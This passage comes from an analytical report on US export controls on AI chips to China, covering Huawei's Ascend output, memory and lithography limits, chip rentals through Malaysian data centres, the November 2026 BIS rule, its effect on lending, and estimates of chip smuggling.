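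McGuire warned about the effects of large deliveries, so the small ones do not show that he was wrong. The chips stored in Hong Kong have the computing performance of about four million H20s. If Beijing admitted them, and Washington and Nvidia allowed the sales, China could receive several times its 2024 supply within months. Since January 2026, Beijing's import policy has probably done more than the American licence terms to keep H200s out of China, and Washington has no control over how long that policy lasts.

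Supporters of sales expected them to keep China dependent on American technology, an argument Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had already made for the H20. Technopolis News reports that in April 2026 Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country". Nvidia claims in its August filing that its exclusion from China helped competitors attract more customers and software developers, who then strengthen those competitors worldwide.

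Chinese companies still depend heavily on Nvidia, as the prices of H200 servers and the orders for RTX cards show. But offering them a better chip did not preserve that dependence, because their government would not let them buy it freely. Supporters could reply that the offer came too late, and that a steady supply from 2022 would have made Beijing much less interested in replacing Nvidia. That is plausible, but the H200 sales cannot test it because they began after more than three years of controls.

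The policy changes have also affected what Nvidia is willing to make for China. Nvidia warns in its filing that new controls may cover a product by the time it is ready to sell, as happened with the H20. It adds that it cannot currently create a competitive data-centre chip that both governments would approve for wide sale in China. Nvidia therefore has little reason to design another chip for China, even when Washington would allow one.

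Zongyuan Zoe Liu, the third expert at the Council on Foreign Relations, doubted that sales would create lasting dependence. She expected China to buy the chips, learn from them and keep working towards self-sufficiency. China has kept that aim but bought fewer chips than she expected. Liu also argued that imposing restrictions and then relaxing them under pressure reduces the leverage of future controls. China's refusal to buy is another reason to expect less leverage, because a threat to stop selling the H200 is weak while Beijing itself keeps most of the supply out.

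## Chinese chip production and what drove it

China can turn away American chips only to the extent that its own companies can replace them. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI processors in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier, according to IDC figures in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Nvidia's shipments fell 44% to 678,000, leaving it with 34% of the market. Huawei had 28%, and four smaller Chinese suppliers, led by Alibaba's chip unit T-Head, had another 19%. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, puts the total Chinese share above half.

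Nvidia had delivered hardly any H200s by June, so most of its 678,000 chips must have been other products. IDC does not identify these products or say whether they include the more advanced B200 and B300, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026). Jensen Huang's statement that Nvidia's share had fallen to zero can hardly refer to the same range of chips.

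Chip counts also understate how much of Nvidia's supply Huawei replaced. Nvidia's shipments fell by about 530,000, and Huawei's rose by at most 272,000. But until April 2025 Nvidia's main product for China was the H20, which does about 15% as much arithmetic as an H100. Huawei's Ascend 910C does about 76% as much, so one 910C replaces roughly five H20s for work limited by arithmetic speed, though the H20 has faster memory.

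### What Huawei makes

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend processors in 2026, compared with 800,000 in 2025. That may prove a little high, since Huawei would have to ship more than 900,000 in the second half of the year. To add up chips of different strengths, researchers convert them into "H100 equivalents" by dividing each chip's arithmetic speed by the H100's. The estimates for 2026 break down as follows:

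| Chip | Arithmetic (H100 = 1) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Type of memory | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 0.76 | 3.2 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950PR | 0.5 | 1.6 | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 0.5 | 4.0 | Mostly Chinese HBM | 320,000 |

430,000 × 0.76 + 1,070,000 × 0.5 ≈ 860,000

Epoch AI's own estimate of Huawei's 2026 production is slightly higher, at 880,000 H100 equivalents. It expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips that year, equivalent to 23 million H100s. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) puts the computing power of Nvidia's output at roughly 25 times that of Huawei's. The 600,000 H200s stored in Hong Kong have about two-thirds as much computing power as all the chips Huawei is expected to make in 2026.

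The older 910C scores higher than the 950 partly because it has no native 8-bit mode, so Epoch AI compares it with the H100 at 16 bits. The 950 is faster in 8-bit work. But its two logic dies are also much smaller, at about 400 square millimetres each, compared with about 665 for each of the 910C's two. TSMC made many of the 910C's dies, while Huawei depends mainly on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, for the 950's. Some of the performance of Huawei's chips in 2025 therefore depended on manufacturing in Taiwan.

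Huawei plans to release the Ascend 960DT in early 2027 with 288 gigabytes of memory and 9.6 terabytes per second of bandwidth, 2.4 times the bandwidth of the 950, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). But Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead over Huawei in performance per chip to grow from about 7 times in 2026 to 17.5 times in 2027, and expects Huawei to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030.

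### Lithography and yield

A chip's performance depends heavily on how many transistors fit into each square millimetre. The finest patterns require extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which export controls keep out of China. SMIC uses older deep-ultraviolet machines and reaches finer patterns by exposing the same layer several times. Each extra exposure takes time, costs money and adds a chance of error. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its newest chips fits 224 million. SMIC's next process will fit only about 20% more than its current one. Epoch AI doubts that Chinese-made machines will solve the problem before 2030.

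A company can make up for larger transistors by using larger dies, but then fewer of them work. Stray defects fall more or less evenly across a silicon wafer, and one defect can ruin a die, so a larger die is more likely to contain one. If D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the area of the die, the share of usable dies, known as the yield, is approximately

yield = e^(−D × A)

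Epoch AI illustrates this with a Huawei phone processor of 137 square millimetres, assuming that 70% of the dies work. The formula then gives a defect rate of 0.0026 per square millimetre. At that rate, about 35% of 400-square-millimetre dies would work, compared with 18% at 665 square millimetres and 12% at 800. The real defect rate may be different, but the calculation shows why Huawei would accept a smaller die once it had to rely on SMIC. Shrinking the die from 665 to 400 square millimetres roughly doubles the usable share of each wafer.

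### Memory

Memory currently limits Huawei's output more than fabrication does. The memory maker CXMT was producing very little HBM at the start of 2026, and Huawei designed the 950 around the shortage. An AI model answers a user in two stages. It first reads the whole prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic but relatively little memory traffic. It then writes the answer piece by piece, and the chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory again for each piece. The 950PR uses slower, more plentiful memory and suits the first stage. Huawei saves its HBM for the 950DT, which handles the second.

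Epoch AI breaks down Nvidia's advantage by comparing it only with the chips Huawei could make using Chinese HBM. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM, and it packs 2.7 times as much computing power into a chip for each gigabyte. Multiplying the two gives the overall gap:

2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200

2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

The memory gap shrinks because CXMT is expanding fast. It should be using 30,000 wafers a month for HBM by the end of 2026, up from 5,000 a year earlier, and 100,000 by the end of 2028. By then Huawei's weak processors will limit it almost as much as its lack of memory, so a government trying to restrain Huawei could no longer rely mainly on memory controls.

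Under an optimistic assumption about Chinese memory plants, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents in 2030. That would be less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028, but at least half of what Nvidia is making in 2026.

### Power and the Horinger data centre

Huawei's chips also use more electricity for the same work, so a data centre full of them delivers less computing power than an American one of the same size. That matters less in China than it would elsewhere, because China has plenty of electricity and builds quickly. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports more than 24 gigawatts of data centres of all kinds in China, compared with 56 in the United States. That is over 40% of the American capacity, but Huawei makes less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, so buildings and power are not the main constraint.

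Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is probably one of the three largest AI data centres in China. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (2026), Cottier and Bye of Epoch AI counted the rooftop cooling units in satellite images to estimate how much heat the buildings could shed, and so how much computing equipment they could run. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI chips, 286 megawatts in all, and three of them were operating. Cottier and Bye used Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's chip sales over time to infer which chips the company had probably installed, about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs.

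Those chips are equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, or 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The estimate is rough, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, which would give Horinger between about 3% and 12% of Colossus 2's capacity if the figure for Colossus 2 is right.

### Software and DeepSeek's use of the Ascend 950

Good chips are of little use without software that spreads work across thousands of them and keeps them busy. Huawei's equivalent of Nvidia's CUDA is CANN. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes such Chinese software as buggy, unstable and poorly documented. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

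Running a finished model is easier than training one, and Chinese chips have made progress at it. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash model now handles substantial live traffic on Huawei's Ascend 950, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). In a two-hour snapshot, users' requests averaged about 98,000 tokens, or pieces of words. The model typically began its answer in 277 milliseconds and wrote about 138 tokens per second for each user.

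Those speeds depend heavily on caching, which lets the system reuse its work on text it has already processed. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026) reports a cache hit rate of 97.2%, so the chips processed only about 2,800 new tokens in an average request. Companies everywhere use caching, and Huawei's chips are clearly good enough for a large commercial service. But the snapshot doesn't show how the chips would perform with 98,000 tokens of new text.

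It is harder to judge how well Chinese chips handle training. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines the delivery company Meituan's claim that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese processors. If the claim is true, Chinese chips can now handle very large training runs, perhaps at considerable extra cost. Most leading Chinese developers still prefer to train on Nvidia chips when they can get them.

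### Policy from before the controls

China was funding a domestic chip industry long before the broad controls of October 2022. The government set up a national chip investment fund of about 139 billion yuan in 2014, a second of 204 billion in 2019 and a third of 344 billion in 2024. The second fund was about 47% larger than the first and the third about 69% larger than the second, so funding was already growing before the controls and grew somewhat faster afterwards. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) notes that the five-year plan for 2016 to 2020 also treated technological self-reliance as a national priority.

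American policy may have partly motivated even the second fund, which came five months after the United States put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾平台生产级推理代码DeepInfer 已承接V4.1 Flash流量* (2026) describes the listing as the point when many Chinese technology companies first understood how suddenly they could lose a chip or an operating system. Comparing China before and after October 2022 would therefore understate the effect of American restrictions, because some companies had already been preparing for them for three years. The comparison would also overstate the effect if it ignored plans that China had made before anyone restricted Huawei.

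Despite the subsidies, few customers had left Nvidia. In the Associated Press's *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026), Huang says the company was "competing just fine" before the controls. Beijing began seriously pressing companies to buy Chinese chips only after American restrictions had interrupted Nvidia's supply. By the time Washington allowed the H200, doing so was settled policy.

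Beijing might eventually have pushed Nvidia out anyway. Patel and colleagues recall that China shut out Google in the 2010s, partly to help its own internet companies. But China had a strong substitute for Google's search engine, and in 2022 it had nothing close to Nvidia's best chips. Without the controls, Beijing would probably have waited until Huawei could supply more of what Chinese AI companies needed. The controls seem to have brought the decision forward by an unknown number of years.

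### Chip bans and tool bans work in opposite directions

Huang has often complained that the controls forced Nvidia to hand Huawei a Chinese market worth $50 billion. Epoch AI concludes that the controls have made it "far harder, slower, and more expensive" for Huawei to compete. Both can be right because they are mostly describing different controls. Those on Nvidia's chips give Huawei customers, while those on advanced lithography machines and foreign HBM limit how many chips Huawei can make for them.

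In 2026 limits on supply mattered more than demand. At its September conference Huawei admitted that it could not keep up with demand, according to Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*. Because Huawei was already selling everything it could make, more customers would not have raised its output that year, and a larger supply of H200s would probably have taken few sales from it. A larger supply might have affected prices and investors' decisions about whether to fund factories that will open in 2028 or later.

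If this is right, banning chip sales while only loosely limiting sales of chipmaking tools is the policy most likely to build up a rival industry. American policy partly fit this pattern in 2024, when the United States blocked Nvidia's best chips but Chinese factories kept buying large amounts of foreign tools. Selling China more chips while tightening the limits on tools would have the opposite effect, but it would immediately give Chinese AI developers more computing power.

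The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. It also argues that even if Huawei increased its output a hundredfold by 2027, it would still produce less than half as much as Nvidia. That claim is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate of nearly 4% for 2026, unless the claim leaves out foreign and non-HBM memory. On either estimate, imports could add computing power much faster than Chinese factories can.

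Controls on tools also change what Chinese companies try to invent. Since SMIC cannot print much smaller transistors, Huawei plans to stack two layers of them, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Stacking requires machines that bond silicon precisely, and most of these are outside the export controls. Epoch AI thinks this probably influenced Huawei's choice. Huawei has begun with phone chips, which are small and run cool, and reports that stacking increased transistor density by 54%. It doesn't plan to use the technique in Ascend chips until 2030. Nvidia expects to stack much denser silicon in 2028, so stacking helps Huawei keep improving but doesn't yet let it catch up.

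### Evidence from software developers

Chip sales and government plans can't easily show what the controls caused, because demand for AI was rising everywhere. Jin and colleagues looked for clearer evidence by counting how often software developers "forked" language-model projects (copied them in order to modify them) on the code-sharing site GitHub. They compared projects associated with China and the United States around the time of major American policy decisions.

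Forks rose by 0.143 per project per week for the Chinese projects and by 0.012 for the American ones. The difference, 0.131, is roughly one extra fork per project every eight weeks. This difference was largest around export controls that directly limited access to advanced chips. After October 2022, Chinese researchers also shifted towards methods that save computing power, such as compressing models and adapting them without full retraining.

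The American projects help to rule out a worldwide surge of interest in open models as the explanation, but not causes specific to China, such as DeepSeek's success or government support for open software. A fork also does not show that anyone bought a Chinese chip, since a freely downloadable model can run just as well on Nvidia hardware. The study is therefore better evidence of a search for independence from foreign AI services than of a switch to Chinese chips.

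Jin and colleagues also cite earlier research that found the restrictions appeared to increase domestic substitution. Their effect on individual chip companies is hard to isolate because Washington tends to restrict the companies that Beijing most wants to support. If a company files more patents after the United States lists it, the cause may be new subsidies, or the company may already have been growing quickly, which could be why Washington listed it. Comparing it with an ordinary unlisted company would not separate these causes. A better comparison would be with companies that received similar support but that the United States listed at a different time or not at all.

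It is even harder to separate the effects of the controls' instability from those of the controls themselves. The events that Jin and colleagues studied tightened the limits and also made the next change harder to predict, so the results combine the two effects. DeepSeek's recent behaviour gives a better hint of the effect of instability. It released the code that runs V4.1 Flash on Huawei's Ascend chips for anyone to use, and the same code supports Nvidia's Blackwell generation. DeepSeek would have little reason to maintain both versions if it were certain that it would never get Nvidia chips again, and less reason to spend effort on Huawei's chips if it were sure of a steady Nvidia supply.

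That work will also remain useful after the conditions that prompted it change. Skilled engineers need a long time to adapt a model to new chips, but once they have, DeepSeek can easily move its traffic to Huawei's chips whenever American rules change. Other companies can reuse the code without repeating the work. Each additional user may expose faults that Huawei can fix, which would make its chips more attractive even if Nvidia's came back on sale.

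### Whether looser rules slowed investment

The United States loosened its chip controls in July 2025 and again in January 2026, and Chinese investment shows no obvious slowdown after either date. Nine of the eleven Chinese suppliers that IDC tracks shipped more chips in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. In September, Huawei brought the training version of its next Ascend chip forward by nine months. CXMT kept expanding rapidly in HBM.

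Equipment orders suggest the same, although they are noisy evidence. The Dutch company Besi makes chip-stacking machines, which are not under US export controls. China's share of its sales rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the last quarter, after the H20 had returned to legal sale. Throughout 2024, as American controls tightened, Besi repeatedly reported weak demand from China. Investment in this equipment seems to have followed the technology and the AI boom more closely than the direction of American policy.

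None of this really tested whether competition from Nvidia would discourage Chinese chipmakers. Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20 and let in few H200s, so Chinese chipmakers faced little competition from the imports Washington had allowed. They were also short of capacity and could expect to sell whatever they made. Many of the factories that expanded in 2026 must have been under construction before the H200 decision, and their owners had little reason to stop halfway.

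The looser rules also left the strictest limits in place. China still could not buy the most advanced lithography machines or legally import the best HBM, so SMIC and CXMT had the same reasons to invest as before. Beijing kept trying to replace American chip-design software after the brief restrictions of 2025 ended. Private investors, who have to recover their money, might react more strongly than state funds to a lasting return of Nvidia, but Chinese import policy has so far shielded them from that competition.

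## Third countries and rented computing power

Chinese AI companies rented Nvidia's best chips over the internet from data centres in Malaysia and other countries, which let them use the chips without importing them. American export rules put few restrictions on this until November 2026. The US government had adopted worldwide limits on chips in January 2025, but it abandoned them four months later and took another eighteen months to settle on a different policy. Meanwhile, banks lent tens of billions of dollars to data centres in Southeast Asia.

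### A worldwide rule that BIS never enforced

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule in its last week in office, requiring a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country. Kirkland's *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework* explains that the rule divided the world into three tiers. Countries in the first tier, mostly close allies, would get chips most easily, and those in the third, including China, would get none. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) meant to cap supplies to the middle tier, which covered most other countries, including Malaysia, India and Brazil.

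BIS softened the licence requirement with exceptions for buyers it considered safe and a scheme for approving data-centre operators. Approved operators would have had to meet basic security standards from January 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of closed models, which developers do not publish. Without this restriction, a country short of chips could get round the limits by obtaining a model trained elsewhere, since weights are only a large file.

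The rule came closer than any other American chip rule to what supporters of compute governance want. If BIS had enforced it, the agency would have had records of large chip purchases in most of the world and could have demanded security measures from the buyers. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, doubted that the rule would reduce total sales much. It expected the caps to hurt companies planning large data centres in places such as Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, but thought customers would build in first-tier countries instead or rent from the big American cloud companies.

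Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. American industry and allied governments protested, and on 13 May BIS announced that it would rescind the rule. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told his enforcement staff not to apply it in the meantime. BIS promised a replacement. Kirkland reported speculation that each country would negotiate its own access to chips.

### Eighteen months without a replacement

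BIS said in its spring 2025 regulatory agenda that the new rule would be "a more streamlined framework" for deploying American AI abroad. The White House budget office received a final rule for review in February 2026, according to Chemical Facility Security News (2026), a blog that follows federal regulation. But BIS did not formally repeal the AI Diffusion Rule until November, in a rule that mainly added restrictions.

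The delay caused confusion about an older control that BIS had never intended to lift. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to sell advanced chips to any company with a Chinese parent, wherever the buyer was. This covered, for example, a Singapore subsidiary of ByteDance buying H100s for its own data centre. The AI Diffusion Rule moved this requirement, for the most powerful chips, to another part of the regulations. When BIS stopped enforcing the new rule, some exporters wondered whether the old requirement still applied.

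BIS answered on 31 May 2026, more than a year later. It confirmed that the requirement still applied to foreign subsidiaries of companies from China and other countries in Country Group D:5, the American arms-embargo list. CM Trade Law, a blog by the law firm Crowell & Moring, reports that BIS let genuine data-centre operators keep using the chips they already had "until further notice". The firm still advised exporters to consider whether to report past violations.

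Kirkland had reached the same conclusion in May 2025, so careful lawyers had not needed the guidance. But an exporter eager to make a sale had a plausible excuse for a year. The requirement for subsidiaries stayed the same throughout, so this is one of the few effects that instability alone clearly caused.

### How Chinese developers rented chips

Renting was legal because export law controls the movement of goods, software and technology, and a chip rented remotely stays where it is. BIS concluded in 2009 that selling computing power over a network was not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Malaysian company could therefore buy H100s and rent them to a Chinese developer that could not legally buy them.

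BIS narrowed this loophole slightly on the day it said it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule. It warned that suppliers might need a licence if they knew that a data centre would train models for Chinese companies and that the models would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Under American export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, so suppliers could not avoid the requirement simply by not asking. But the warning mostly did not apply to ordinary commercial work, such as training a chatbot.

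Malaysia became the main centre of the business. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that very large data centres from Johor to Senawang had become a key source of Nvidia computing power for China's leading AI companies (cited in Parekh, 2026). Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2% of all investment the country approved in the first nine months of 2026.

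Chinese demand accounts for an uncertain share of these sums. Malaysia's 117 data-centre projects could draw 23.5 gigawatts, almost as much as all the data centres in China, so most of that capacity must still be unbuilt. A Shanghai-based manager told Mustaffa that operators had reserved large amounts of electricity early to lock in the price, and had set aside half the capacity for Chinese clients. Many of the data centres also run social media and online shops, which need fewer advanced chips.

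Renting preserves a government's leverage far better than selling does, because the government can later cut off the customer. Patel and colleagues, in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (2026), argue that rented access let the United States monitor Chinese laboratories and stop them almost instantly. Renting also kept the profits in American hands and made China slightly less eager to use its own chips.

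Monitoring of rentals was possible but mostly did not happen. In December 2026 Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said his officials lacked proper records of who had bought advanced Nvidia chips in the country, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). If the government did not know who owned the chips, it probably did not know who was renting them either. American officials could have required regular reports from data centres as a condition of supply, but the 2025 rules left most rentals outside the licensing system.

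### The rule of November 2026

BIS released its new rule in mid-November, and it took effect on the 19th. The central provision requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world if the supplier knows the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another D:5 country. BIS controlled the chips according to what the data centre would do with them and did not declare remote access to be an export, so the 2009 opinion still applies, but more narrowly.

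Computing power counts as significant above a total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million, or about 760 H100s. Del Sozzo and colleagues' comparison implies that the best Nvidia chip on the American market has 3.54 times the TPP of an H200, which has the same TPP as an H100, so about 215 of these newer chips would reach the limit. A small Chinese company can still rent a few hundred H100s for research without involving BIS, but training a leading model takes far more.

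BIS adds together data centres that share work over a network and function as a unit, so an operator cannot easily avoid the limit by spreading its Chinese customers over several sites. Morrison Foerster expects companies to challenge how BIS counts them. The licence requirement also applies if an operator imports chips for other customers and later rents them to Chinese ones. If a foreign data centre will not disclose who owns it, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of the forbidden use.

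Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions", so BIS can deny them new chips. That threat could work well on a company that must keep replacing its hardware, but less well on one willing to run its existing chips until they wear out.

The deadline looks unrealistic, since most companies in the CSIS survey reported waiting more than twice that long, on average, for a licence decision. Unless BIS processes these applications much faster, many operators will have to drop their Chinese customers before it decides whether they can keep them.

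A separate provision requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the final customer is. BIS described these countries as having "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports (Stan 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). An American cloud company in Johor can therefore import chips without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor there has to apply for one. The exemption does not let the American company rent more than 12 million TPP to Chinese customers.

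The limit on Chinese customers exempts computing for recommendation systems, which choose what to show people on social media and shopping sites. The exemption makes commercial sense for companies such as ByteDance. But the chips that rank videos can also train language models, so BIS would need a way to check what the chips were running.

The new rule also repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights. Washington had announced limits on chips for a data-centre company in Malaysia, withdrawn them, and introduced different ones within 22 months. The AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed some imports up to a national cap, whereas the new rule sets no cap but makes each purchase depend on a licence and on who the customers are.

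Lawyers had expected some of this. Wiley calls the rule "long-awaited", and Congress was already considering a bill on the same subject, the Remote Access Security Act. Morrison Foerster says other parts came as a surprise, and it calls BIS's claims about whether earlier rentals to Chinese companies were legal "significant but contestable". If BIS pursues those claims, operators could face penalties for business that the agency's own published opinions seemed to permit.

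*Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) presents the rule as the first policy response to a scandal at Nvidia. Jensen Huang had resigned a few days earlier over his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Officials could hardly have written such a complicated rule in a few days, so the scandal probably affected its timing more than its content.

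The rule's authorship was also unusual. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy in the White House. A fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." Foreign governments that want assurances about chips now have to consider the Treasury and the National Security Council as well as BIS.

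### Halted shipments and stalled loans

Nvidia reacted within days by telling server makers, including Dell and Supermicro, to suspend shipments of AI servers to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, according to *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia* (Morales, 2026). Some customers had already ordered those servers. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) adds that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips.

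Banks became cautious too, and *Bloomberg* reported on 25 November that they had slowed or paused several loans. Faisal (2026) summarises its findings in *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans*. A Chinese account, CFi.CN's *美AI芯片新规重挫亚洲数据中心融资 数百亿贷款骤停* (2026), adds a Thai project, and AsiaOne's *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (2026) describes two more.

| Borrower | Loan | Site | Known customers | Lenders' response | Source |
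|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge Data Centres | $6.6 billion | Malaysia | ByteDance and others | Some held off for further checks | Faisal |
| Zankore | Up to $3.1 billion | Indonesia | Not reported | Stopped bringing in other lenders | AsiaOne |
| PaleBlueDot | About $600 million | South Korea | Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company | Asked whether it needs a licence | AsiaOne |
| Aolani | $480 million | Not reported | ByteDance | Several discussed pulling out | Faisal |
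| Digital Halo | $372 million | Malaysia | Alibaba and others | One bank declined | Faisal |
| Not named | $300 million | Thailand | Not reported | One fund withdrew | CFi.CN |

These loans come to about $11.5 billion. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or suppliers have delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), which summarises the article by Nanos and colleagues. The two totals aren't directly comparable, because the loans pay for data centres and the cloud contracts pay for their use. A delay also costs much less than a cancellation. As of 29 November, Faisal knew of no loan that had fallen through completely.

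The lending boom has not ended. AsiaOne reports that borrowers in Asia and the Pacific raised $36.9 billion for data centres between January and 2 December 2026, 45% more than in 2025, though nearly all of that came before the rule. Nvidia has offered some customers financial guarantees, which would reduce the banks' losses if a project failed. Singapore bankers expected deals for chips in Southeast Asia to slow by six to twelve months. The Shanghai-based manager whom Mustaffa interviewed thought up to half the region's signed future capacity might never be built, but some of that capacity was speculative anyway.

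Lenders would show some of this caution after any new licence requirement, even if Washington never changed the rule again. A bank that lends for chips needs to know that the borrower can get them, and some lenders may now insist on seeing the licence first. Citigroup and JPMorgan wrote a clause into the Bridge loan that makes the borrower responsible for complying with export controls and could let lenders declare a default if it does not.

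Other precautions guard against further rule changes. Zankore's lenders are considering whether BIS might refuse a licence or withdraw one after granting it. Five days after the rule took effect, analysts at S&P Global Ratings predicted that lenders and operators would probably stay cautious even if Washington reversed it immediately, because they had seen how far American policy could reach. If the analysts are right, loosening the rule will not undo all its effects, and the next country that Washington asks to rely on American chips may have to pay more to borrow.

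Keeping the original caps might have avoided some of these losses. Investors would have known from early 2025 that Malaysia could import only a limited number of chips, and would probably have built less there. Permanently allowing rentals would also have avoided the losses, but it would have given Chinese developers more computing power. Washington instead dropped the caps, which encouraged companies to build data centres, and later restricted their customers, which made it harder for the companies to recover their investment.

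### How many restricted chips are already in China

The November rule also responded to smuggling, which may have supplied China with more chips than any licence did. Patel and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips with a total power demand of more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. The estimate excludes the weaker chips Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. It comes from a model of chip production and destinations that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers, so outsiders cannot easily check it.

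If all the chips were H100s and each needed 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, there would be about 1.1 million of them. Together they would have more computing power than all the chips Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. This is only a rough guide, because the actual chips must be a mixture of older and newer models.

Nanos and colleagues support the estimate with trade statistics. China's customs records show 75 times as much server value arriving from Taiwan as Taiwan's records show leaving for China. Taiwan records a shipment's first destination, while China records where the goods were made, so a server that travels from Taiwan to China through Malaysia appears as an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's records and as an import from Taiwan in China's.

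The gap alone does not prove smuggling, because it includes ordinary servers, which are legal to sell to China, and licensed H200s, which reach China from Taiwan by way of the United States. Prices are better evidence. Servers that came through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, more than the average server that Taiwan sends to the United States, and their average price rose sharply in 2026. Ordinary servers cost far less, so many of these shipments probably contained AI chips. However, the prices do not identify which chips, and some weaker models need no licence.

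Nanos and colleagues estimate the suspicious trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. They believe that even more chips reach China through the United States, and the licence requirement for five foreign countries would do little to stop that flow. They also note that Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

If the estimate is roughly right, the official export figures greatly understate China's supply of computing power. Some of the Chinese progress that studies attribute to clever software or domestic chips may then be due to smuggled hardware. Smuggled chips also give Washington none of the leverage that rented ones do. Chinese developers who lose access to data centres in Malaysia now have more reason to buy chips on the black market or from Huawei. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis expects some to move their training to China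 and keep running finished models abroad.

### How partners hedge

Malaysia has cooperated with Washington while trying to keep its Chinese investors. The day before the rule took effect, Johari told data-centre operators to comply, though Washington had not yet formally told Malaysia what the rule required. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that the ministry would notify the 117 projects once Washington did so. When the United States blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies on 24 November, Malaysia's trade ministry arranged for operators to be told not to host or serve them.

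Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim set out the limits of this cooperation on 1 December. According to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026), he accepted an American condition that US companies making chips in Malaysia export them only to the United States. "We have no other choice", he said, if the country wanted to develop its chip industry. But he would not agree to anything that stopped Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets.

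Investment helps to explain his position. In the first nine months of 2026, Malaysia approved about 60 billion ringgit of investment from American companies and about 38 billion from Chinese companies. It has good reason to avoid choosing between the two countries, especially when the American rules might change again. The United States has also threatened import restrictions and further licence requirements against countries that tolerate evasion, and open defiance could bring either.

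Johari's request for the names of chip importers shows how Washington could gain more from its relationship with Malaysia. Malaysia says it is willing to stop illegal re-exports but does not know where the chips are, while American exporters know at least who their first customers were. Sharing that information would help both governments whatever Washington decided about its rules the following year, and would give Malaysia a practical reason to keep cooperating.

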